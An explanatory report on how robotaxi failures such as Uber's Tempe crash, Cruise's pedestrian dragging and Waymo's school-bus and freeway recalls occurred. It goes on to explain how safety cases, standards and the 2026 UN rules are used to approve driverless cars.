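Regulators learned of Waymo's school bus violations from bus cameras, police citations and television news, not from crash data. Investigations and recall filings describe individual failures in far more detail than crash statistics do, and they sometimes show which safeguard was missing. In many recent cases, the car detected the objects around it but misinterpreted the scene.

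### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place without a crosswalk. The car had a lidar, eight radars, eleven cameras and a safety driver, and its sensors were working. In its final report, the NTSB used the car's recorded data to reconstruct how the software had interpreted her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
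|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
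| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. Without them it could not tell that she was moving sideways, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software assumed she would move as that class usually does, which for a vehicle or bicycle meant along the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. People cross roads like this every day, so the failure came more from a gap in the design than from a rare scenario.

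The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but no alarm alerted the driver when it began. Uber had also not programmed the car to brake hard when braking could lessen a collision but not prevent it. After the delay, the car sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. It was travelling at about 39 mph when it hit her.

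The recorded speeds allow an estimate of what better software could have achieved. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph. The car was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash, so a correct prediction at that moment would have prevented it. Even 1.2 seconds before impact, braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph.

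Radar and lidar both detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash, so more sensors would not have helped. A tracker that kept her earlier positions regardless of how the system classified her would have shown her crossing the road. Uber later made that change and also let the car use its full permitted braking to make a crash less severe. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo's braking could prevent or reduce the severity of collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph, about 1 mph below the car's speed.

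The safety driver looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. According to The Nation Thailand, the NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. That finding is reasonable for a test programme that relied on the driver in emergencies, but a driverless car needs some other defence against the same software errors.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

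On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. Fortune (2024) reports that the robotaxi ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath. It dragged her 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before the impact. The software then mistook the collision for an impact on the robotaxi's side. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the software had lost track of where the woman was and did not recognise that the robotaxi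 was already in the lane next to the kerb. A side camera could see her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them.

Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor side impact because it takes the car out of traffic, but in this case the car dragged a pedestrian as it pulled over, which caused much of the harm. A stricter rule could have prevented the dragging without any improvement in perception. The software had been tracking the pedestrian directly ahead moments before it registered a collision, and that should have been enough to keep the car still until a person had checked the scene.

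### Waymo and stopped school buses

The federal inquiry into Waymo's behaviour around school buses began with a television report from Atlanta in September 2025. In its letter to the company, NHTSA described a Waymo that came out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus whose red lights were flashing and whose stop arm was out. By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 more cases. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), one Waymo drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

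Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. This changed the inputs to the older feature, which had been harmless until then. A car that had stopped for a school bus could now calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way.

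Waymo installed a software fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. In the United States, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, so a software recall can come after every car has received the update.

The violations continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin district had counted 23 by late January. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) describes one from 12 January. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

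The car met Koopman's first condition for remote assistance, which is requesting help when it is needed. The failure concerned his fourth condition, that the assistant must rarely be wrong. The November correction could not have prevented this failure because it dealt with cars that moved off to avoid blocking a bus.

The school district asked Waymo not to drive during the hours when school buses pick up and drop off students. That would have narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) until the company understood the problem. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman notes that Waymo refused, and asks what evidence of rule-breaking should make a company stop driving. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

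On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the correction had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. NHTSA has not yet found that the remedy failed. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour further and has received no citations since March 2026.

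### Flooded roads and closed freeways

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio. Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), states that the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove in anyway. A checker that looks only for obstacles above the road would probably not have stopped it, because flat water doesn't stick up. The car needed either an estimate of the water's depth or a rule to stop when the depth was unknown.

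Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from higher-speed roads when and where flooding was more likely, using weather controls and changes to its maps. This avoids a hazard that the software cannot yet handle, but it depends on predicting where the hazard will appear. The restrictions of 20 April were apparently not enough. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

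Freeway roadworks caused a longer series of failures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones six times in Phoenix in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A passenger in another such incident in May told CBS News that the car had sped up among construction signs and flashing lights.

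Waymo stopped freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began sending out new software on 16 June. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and slowed a car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that entered a construction zone. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

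The failures recurred in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one, on 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction zone south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that in such a "traffic break" police cars weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to clear a stretch of road ahead. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks before moving to California, but stayed behind the police the first time because they obviously did not want anyone to pass.

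California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles over a problem with closed freeway lanes. At the end of the month it was still working on a remedy and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

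### The officer who disappeared from view

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, over how its cars behave at junctions where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a crash on 8 May 2026, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes using the filing. The Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction appeared clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. An *NHTSA SGO crash report* from Austin that month, probably about the same crash, gives the Waymo's speed as 8 mph and records no injuries.

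The car had interpreted the signal correctly at first, but it treated the instruction as over once the officer was out of sight. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed the update on 6 November, six months after the crash. There has been too little driving since then to judge whether the update works.

### Smoke and poor visibility

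Two cases involving other companies are closer to ordinary failures of perception. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that Zoox recalled more than a hundred robotaxis in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke, after one had driven into an active emergency. Zoox's cars have several types of sensor, but smoke can hide the road from some of them without being detected as an obstacle. A monitor that measured visibility could have slowed the car even if the software had no category for smoke.

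The same article mentions a US investigation into how Tesla's self-driving software performs in reduced visibility. Tesla relies on cameras, so sun glare, fog or dust can weaken its main source of information about the road. This is the clearest case for a second type of sensor, above all radar, but an investigation alone does not show that the cameras caused any particular crash. NHTSA also opened an investigation into Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, one day after the service began in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

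### Which defences could have caught these failures

The last column of the table is a judgement based on the published facts. None of the companies has reported testing these alternatives on the original scenes.

| Case | What the car sensed | What went wrong | Request for help | Defence that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | The pedestrian, more than 5 seconds ahead | Changing classes, discarded positions, delayed braking | Alarm to the safety driver 0.2 seconds before impact | Tracking that ignores class; immediate braking |
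| Cruise, 2023 | The pedestrian before impact, her legs briefly afterwards | Mistook the collision for a side impact | None reported before it pulled over | Staying still after possible contact with a person |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | The bus, well enough to stop for it | Calculated that it was blocking the bus | None reported | A fixed rule against passing an extended stop arm |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | The bus, but not its signals with certainty | The remote assistant gave a wrong answer | Yes | A second check of the answer |
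| Flooded road | Water that might be impassable | Slowed but did not stop | None reported | Stopping when the depth is unknown; a narrower ODD |
| Freeway roadworks | Cones and other hazards, but not always the closure | Wrong priorities, unrecognised zones, or both | None reported | Current closure data; a rule against entering closed lanes |
| Traffic break | Not published | Tried to pass the police | None reported | A rule to stay behind police cars that are blocking traffic |
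| Hand signal | The officer, until traffic hid them | Did not keep to the instruction | None reported | Keeping the instruction in force; caution where views are blocked |
| Zoox and smoke | Smoke not identified | Drove into an emergency scene | None reported | A monitor for visibility |
| Tesla in poor visibility | Still under investigation | Still under investigation | Not published | A second sensor type; slowing down |

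In most of the Waymo cases, the car detected the relevant objects but misjudged how it had to respond to them. A third type of sensor would not have kept the car from wrongly inferring that a stopped bus was waiting for it to move. A checker that only prevents collisions would have approved many of these paths because nothing was in the way. In its school bus filing, Waymo points out that the sensors could still detect pedestrians while the cars drove past the buses. That gives some protection to a child who is already in view, but the law makes drivers wait because a child may come out from behind the bus too late for any car to stop.

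The pattern has exceptions even among cars with several types of sensor. Zoox's smoke recall concerns something its software failed to identify. It is unclear from Waymo's roadworks filing how many of its cars did not recognise the construction zone at all. Two older Waymo recalls concerned poles and the predicted movement of a towed vehicle, according to Geo News. In Santa Monica, a car ahead hid the child until she was almost in the Waymo's path, so a lower speed beside the queue was the measure most likely to have helped.

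Checkers can also help against errors of meaning, because they can enforce traffic rules as well as safe distances. A ban on passing a bus with its stop arm out would have blocked the fault of autumn 2025, since those cars had already recognised that they should stop. At the junction in Austin, a rule requiring caution wherever something could be hidden, like the fourth rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), might have kept the car slow enough to avoid the vehicle behind the obstruction.

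Such rules are harder to write for roadworks. Cones sometimes close a lane and sometimes guide traffic into one that is normally closed, and stopping on a freeway when the right path is uncertain creates a new danger. Hogan argues that this was always going to be the hard part for robotaxis, because people improvise rules when the usual ones fail, such as by waving each other through a junction with broken lights. An engineer can add a rule for each improvisation after seeing it, but this slow cycle of failing and fixing doesn't work when the distribution of scenarios has a heavy tail.

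Several failures also had a simpler cause than a lack of social understanding, because the software did not retain information the car needed and had a few seconds earlier. Uber's software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, Cruise's lost track of a woman it had just been following, and Waymo's did not keep to an officer's instruction. Engineers can test for this systematically by hiding an important person or object in a simulation for a second or two and checking that the car still behaves as if it were there.

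### Did the fixes hold?

The school bus and freeway corrections did not eliminate the failures they were meant to prevent, and the incident counts are not enough to tell whether they made those failures rarer. Waymo recorded 13 roadworks events in the April and May incidents that led to its June recall, and 11 closed-lane events between 1 October and 9 November. It expanded its service area between the two periods and does not publish how often its cars encounter closed freeway lanes, so the failure rate could have fallen considerably even though the count hardly changed.

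The same caution applies to NHTSA's statement about school buses. The fault described in the recall existed for about two months before it was corrected, and the query came almost a year after the correction. Most of the incidents could therefore fall in the later period even if the weekly rate had dropped by more than half. But the recall may not explain every case. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, a starting point several months before Waymo released the software it blamed.

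Waymo could settle the question for school buses with its own records. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told a local television station that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. By the zero-failure bound, 3,000 encounters without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the cars fail in fewer than one in 1,000. Collecting that many might take a week or two. To support a limit of one in 100,000, Waymo would need 300,000 encounters without a failure, which would take nearly two years at 3,000 a week. Only encounters with the bus displaying its stop signals should count, so both periods would be longer in practice. Closed freeway lanes and traffic breaks are probably much less common, so a company that returns to freeways within weeks of a correction is unlikely to have handled enough of them without a failure.

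### What case reports leave out

Failures enter the public record mostly where people or cameras observe them. School Transportation News reports that Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses, so a Waymo that passes one illegally is very likely to be recorded. In a district without cameras, the same fault could go unnoticed. NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had occurred before the televised one. Harmless missed detections leave no such evidence, which may make errors of meaning look more common than errors of detection. Good collision avoidance has a similar effect because it prevents many crashes, leaving traffic violations as the most visible failures.

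Case reports also lack a denominator, the number of times the cars met the same situation. Austin's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. Waymo's 23 came in roughly half a school year, so they were about 0.7% of the total for that period. Waymo's cars broke the rule less often than other drivers only if they made up more than 0.7% of the traffic that met stopped buses, and the published figures do not include that share. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA also keeps the total number of incidents in its inquiry confidential.

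The company usually writes the account of what caused a failure. In a recall filing, this account is only a few sentences long, and "and/or" can join two quite different explanations, as it does in the filing on roadworks. Filings are also uneven evidence of safety, because a company that reports its faults promptly will look less safe than one that doesn't.

The Cruise case shows how badly this reliance can go wrong. According to Luu's notes on the report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew by the next morning that the car had dragged the woman. Yet Fortune reports that in early communication with some regulators, Cruise said only that the car had stopped after hitting her. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging. Koopman (2024) had to analyse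 the crash and its aftermath from reports that Cruise had commissioned, including a redacted version of Exponent's.

Federal investigators can demand the data, so the record of the Tempe crash is detailed enough to recalculate the car's stopping distance. The NTSB's reports on the Austin school buses and the Santa Monica crash are still preliminary. Koopman expects the final report on the buses to take 12 to 24 months, and by then Waymo will probably have replaced the software several times.

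## Safety cases and the approval of driverless cars

Before each release, a robotaxi company has to decide whether its new software is safe enough, and in much of the world a public authority also has to approve the car. Crash records and recalls come too late for that decision because they describe older versions of the software. A safety case supports the decision by combining all the evidence available at the time.

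### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case begins with a claim about the whole car, for example that it is free of unreasonable risk on the streets of one city in any weather except snow. Engineers divide this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test. One might be that the car can stop for pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans. That claim could rest on three more: the car passes vans slowly, perception detects a pedestrian within 0.2 seconds of her becoming visible, and the brakes slow the car by at least 6 m/s every second. The evidence would be speed logs, labelled recordings and brake tests.

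The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In this example it is a stopping-distance calculation, which holds only if the pedestrian moves no faster than an assumed speed. Once engineers write that assumption down, a reviewer can challenge it. The reviewer might also ask whether the recordings include small children, or whether the software has changed since the tests. Safety engineers call such reasons for doubt defeaters, and a good safety case lists and answers them.

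If a safety case's main claim depends on ten smaller ones and engineers are 95% sure of each, they can be only about 60% sure of all ten when the doubts are independent, and in the worst case only 50%. In practice, nobody can calculate such a total for a driverless car. The Waymo paper *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) states that engineers cannot yet combine risks from so many different sources into one figure.

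### What the four standards require

Four standards shape most safety cases for driverless cars, and each deals with a different source of error:

| Standard | Subject | A question it raises about a stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | What does the car do if the camera fails? |
| ISO 21448 | Insufficient performance without a fault | How often does a working detector miss a sign in low sun? |
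| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of AI components | Do the training images include damaged and half-hidden signs? |
| UL 4600 | The safety case itself | Has the argument left anything out? |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily a driver could prevent it. The rating determines how strict the development methods must be, but the standard sets no failure rate for software. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into known and unknown and requires numerical acceptance criteria, but developers choose the values.

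ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 and has already marked it for revision. The document describes properties of AI systems that can support a convincing safety claim, but it does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail (ISO, 2024).

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists topics and common mistakes that a safety case has to address, but it sets no level of performance for the car. It requires an independent assessment, as well as indicators that show whether the claims still hold once the cars are on the road. For example, if a company claims that its cars miss at most one stop sign in 20,000, it has to count the misses in service and revise the safety case if there are too many.

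### From missed stop signs to 95% of frames

The British Standards Institution's worked example of ISO/PAS 8800, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), derives the requirements for a network that detects road signs in camera images. A safety analysis of the whole car first sets a limit on the number of stop signs missed per 1,000 miles. Dividing this limit by the number of stop signs the car is likely to encounter in that distance gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign.

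The network processes one frame at a time, and each sign appears in many frames. Engineers work out in how many of these frames the network must detect the sign for the car to respond safely. They use the car's top speed and its braking on a bad road to decide how far away detection must begin. The network must therefore detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. It must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position and rarely report a sign that isn't there.

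Hawkins does not state how many misses are permitted and gives no calculation for the 95% figure, so these numbers are invented. Suppose the car meets 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles and may miss one sign in 20,000, or one every 100,000 miles. At 30 mph it covers the last 80 metres in about six seconds and captures 60 frames at ten frames a second. Suppose it stops too late if the network misses the sign in ten particular consecutive frames. If each miss were independent of the others, the chance of missing the sign in all ten would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, and the car would easily meet its target.

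But successive frames show the same sign in the same light, perhaps behind the same branch. If each miss has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the chance of missing the sign in all ten is 0.05 × 0.9⁹, or about one in 50. In the extreme case, the network detects 19 of every 20 signs in all their frames and the twentieth in none. It still meets the 95% requirement, but the car would miss ten stop signs every 1,000 miles. Treating frames as independent is the same mistake as assuming that redundant channels fail independently.

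Engineers can set the requirement for stop-sign detection per sign and count each sign once in the test, however many frames show it. To support a limit of one miss in 20,000 signs with 95% confidence, they would need to test about 60,000 different signs without a miss. A stored map of stop signs would let the car rely less on its camera, except at signs installed since the last map update.

The next steps of the example introduce further gaps. Hawkins replaces the three requirements with a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. Because the score combines missed signs, false detections and position errors, fewer false detections could offset missed signs. Engineers therefore have to show that any network meeting the threshold also meets all three original requirements.

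The network must reach that score across several levels of rain, fog, glare, daylight, damage and obstruction, which together make 1,728 combinations. The training data should include every realistic combination for every type of sign. With 43 types, that could mean up to about 74,000 cases, but the data set has only about 52,000 images. Hawkins fills gaps with artificial images, including some with rain and glare created by a generative model. The evidence for the rarest conditions therefore depends partly on how realistic those images are.

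### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless cars. The rules come in two matching texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for members of a 1958 agreement, who recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of a 1998 agreement, which also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own cars. Under a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), members of the 1958 agreement have six months from 30 July to object, so Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

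UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* summarises manufacturers' main duties. A manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, a set of procedures for controlling risk from design to retirement. It must show that its test environments, including simulators, are credible and that the car poses no unreasonable risk. After launch, it must monitor the cars and report on their performance, and the cars must store safety data. In the United States, recalls already provide some of this feedback, but usually only after a defect has appeared on the road.

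The rules contain no numerical pass mark. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the safety case as the centre of the January draft and notes that the draft's performance requirements are qualitative. One states that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) records a similar explanation from Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group. The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

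According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the draft's central principle is that the system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance that would ask each manufacturer to explain how it applies this principle. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the proposal allows for comparison with a reference driver as well as approaches based on behaviour.

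These approaches could lead to different verdicts on the Santa Monica crash. Waymo estimates that its car hit the child at a lower speed than an attentive driver would have. But a careful driver might have been going slower than 17 mph when passing a queue of cars outside a school. A comparison that starts when the child appears leaves out that earlier choice of speed.

Much of the detail is unsettled. Documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs show that in the autumn of 2026 the UK identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that had no provisions for assessing them. Japan proposed a review of how the rules apply to end-to-end models, because investigators may be unable to reproduce such a model's decision or find the cause of an accident.

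### Where the EU, UK, US and China stand

The EU has had its own approval rules for driverless cars since 2022. An authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale, and it uses spot checks and tests to assess the manufacturer's safety argument. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than manual driving in comparable services and situations. In a footnote, it suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use other measures. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets this limit would take 30 million hours without a death. At 25 mph, that is 750 million miles, almost three times Waymo's total driverless mileage to June 2026.

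The 2022 text, which the EU has since amended, also sets concrete tests. A car going up to 60 km/h (37 mph) must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at walking pace. If something hides the pedestrian, the car only has to reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h (12 mph). In Santa Monica, that would have meant hitting the child at no more than about 4.6 mph. Waymo reported a speed of "under 6 mph", which is too imprecise to show whether its car would have met this requirement.

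The UK supports the UN rules and has helped work out how to apply them. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already uses a very similar standard, that automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

The United States voted for the UN rules, but Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not copy their text into its own regulations. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval before sale if the vehicles meet existing standards. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency began work on performance requirements for automated driving in March 2026. By law these must be objective, which is hard to reconcile with a safety case that assessors have to judge as a whole. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance for the first time since 2017 and plans to include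 a chapter on safety cases.

NHTSA can exempt cars that do not meet existing standards, such as those without a steering wheel. It now adjusts the conditions of these exemptions as the technology develops, so it can allow a small service at first and a larger one later. Between June 2025 and July 2026, its follow-up on companies' crash reports contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls.

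China also voted for the rules and has been heavily involved in leading the UN work. Like the United States, it belongs to the 1998 agreement, not the 1958 one, so the new requirements will apply there only as far as it adopts them in its own regulations.

### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Waymo has published the criteria it uses to approve a new version of its software or a new service area. Favarò and colleagues list twelve:

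| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards, their causes and the measures against them |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance | Performance in conflicts that other road users start |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, compared with human drivers |
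| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | How well the car obeys traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how fast new ones appear |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by their worst plausible result |
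| Risk management | Known risks that remain above "very low" |
| Field safety | Problems on the road that may require suspending service |

Waymo's benchmark for collision avoidance is a model of a driver who is sober, alert and already looking at the danger. Waymo grades scenarios in groups, so good results in some scenarios can offset a poor result in another. The high-severity criterion deals most directly with rare scenarios and, like the Good–Turing estimate, is based on how often new kinds of scenario appear. But Waymo also prioritises improvements partly by how frequent a scenario is, which could leave the rarest ones until last.

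Specialists responsible for each method report their results to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. Besides weighing passes and failures, the board decides where and in what conditions the new version may drive, how quickly the company releases it, and how many miles the fleet may cover. Limiting the mileage reduces the harm that undiscovered faults can cause. For example, if engineers can show only that a release causes fewer than one serious injury per million miles, the expected number of serious injuries in the first 100,000 miles is less than 0.1.

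Favarò and colleagues published these criteria in May 2025. Three months later, Waymo released the software that led its cars to pass stopped school buses. If the company followed its published process, the review failed to catch this fault, even though traffic law was one of the criteria. Waymo also kept driving during school bus hours after the district asked it to stop, although its field safety programme allows for a partial suspension. Outsiders cannot tell how many faults the reviews have caught. Favarò and colleagues say that single events have blocked releases in the past, but they publish neither the cases nor the targets a release must meet.

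### Can a company judge its own case?

Supporters of safety cases point out that a fixed driving test can contain only scenarios its designers thought of, and that developers can tune their software to pass it. In a safety case, a developer can include a proof about braking, a simulation of hidden pedestrians and a fleet's crash record, but has to explain how they fit together, which also exposes weak steps. Because Hawkins set out the reasoning from missed signs to frames, a reader can see where it assumes independence. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (2026), which represents the officials who license drivers and register vehicles, supported the UN draft's preference for performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

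The main objection to safety cases is that the developer writes the argument and chooses the evidence. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for reasons to believe it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and had missed serious dangers. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has long argued that analysts should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

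Waymo tries to reduce this bias by having certified safety experts who did not develop the methods write the safety case, which another reviewer checks for bias. This is better than letting each team defend its own work, but Favarò and colleagues describe that reviewer as internal too. The UN rules add outside audits, and European authorities can run their own tests. But outsiders still depend on the company for most of the data, and a company can leave out a serious incident, as Cruise did when it failed to disclose that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Auditors therefore need access to the original recordings as well as the company's summary.

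A second objection is that there is no agreed level of acceptable risk from unknown scenarios. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready, and Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks later. Until then, two authorities could read the same safety case and reach opposite decisions. Defenders reply that a single limit on deaths would give false precision, since no company could test whether its cars met it before launch. That is a good reason not to rely on such a limit alone, but it doesn't rule out limits on things that companies can measure earlier, such as missed signs or the rate at which new hazards appear.

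Regulators could also require companies to say in advance what would prove their claims wrong. In its safety case, a company might state how many illegal passes of a school bus would make it stop driving at school times. Near misses could give earlier warnings than crashes. In work listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested possible indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.88. But such an indicator depends on reliable measurements. If perception misses a pedestrian altogether, the car's log may show an empty road until impact.
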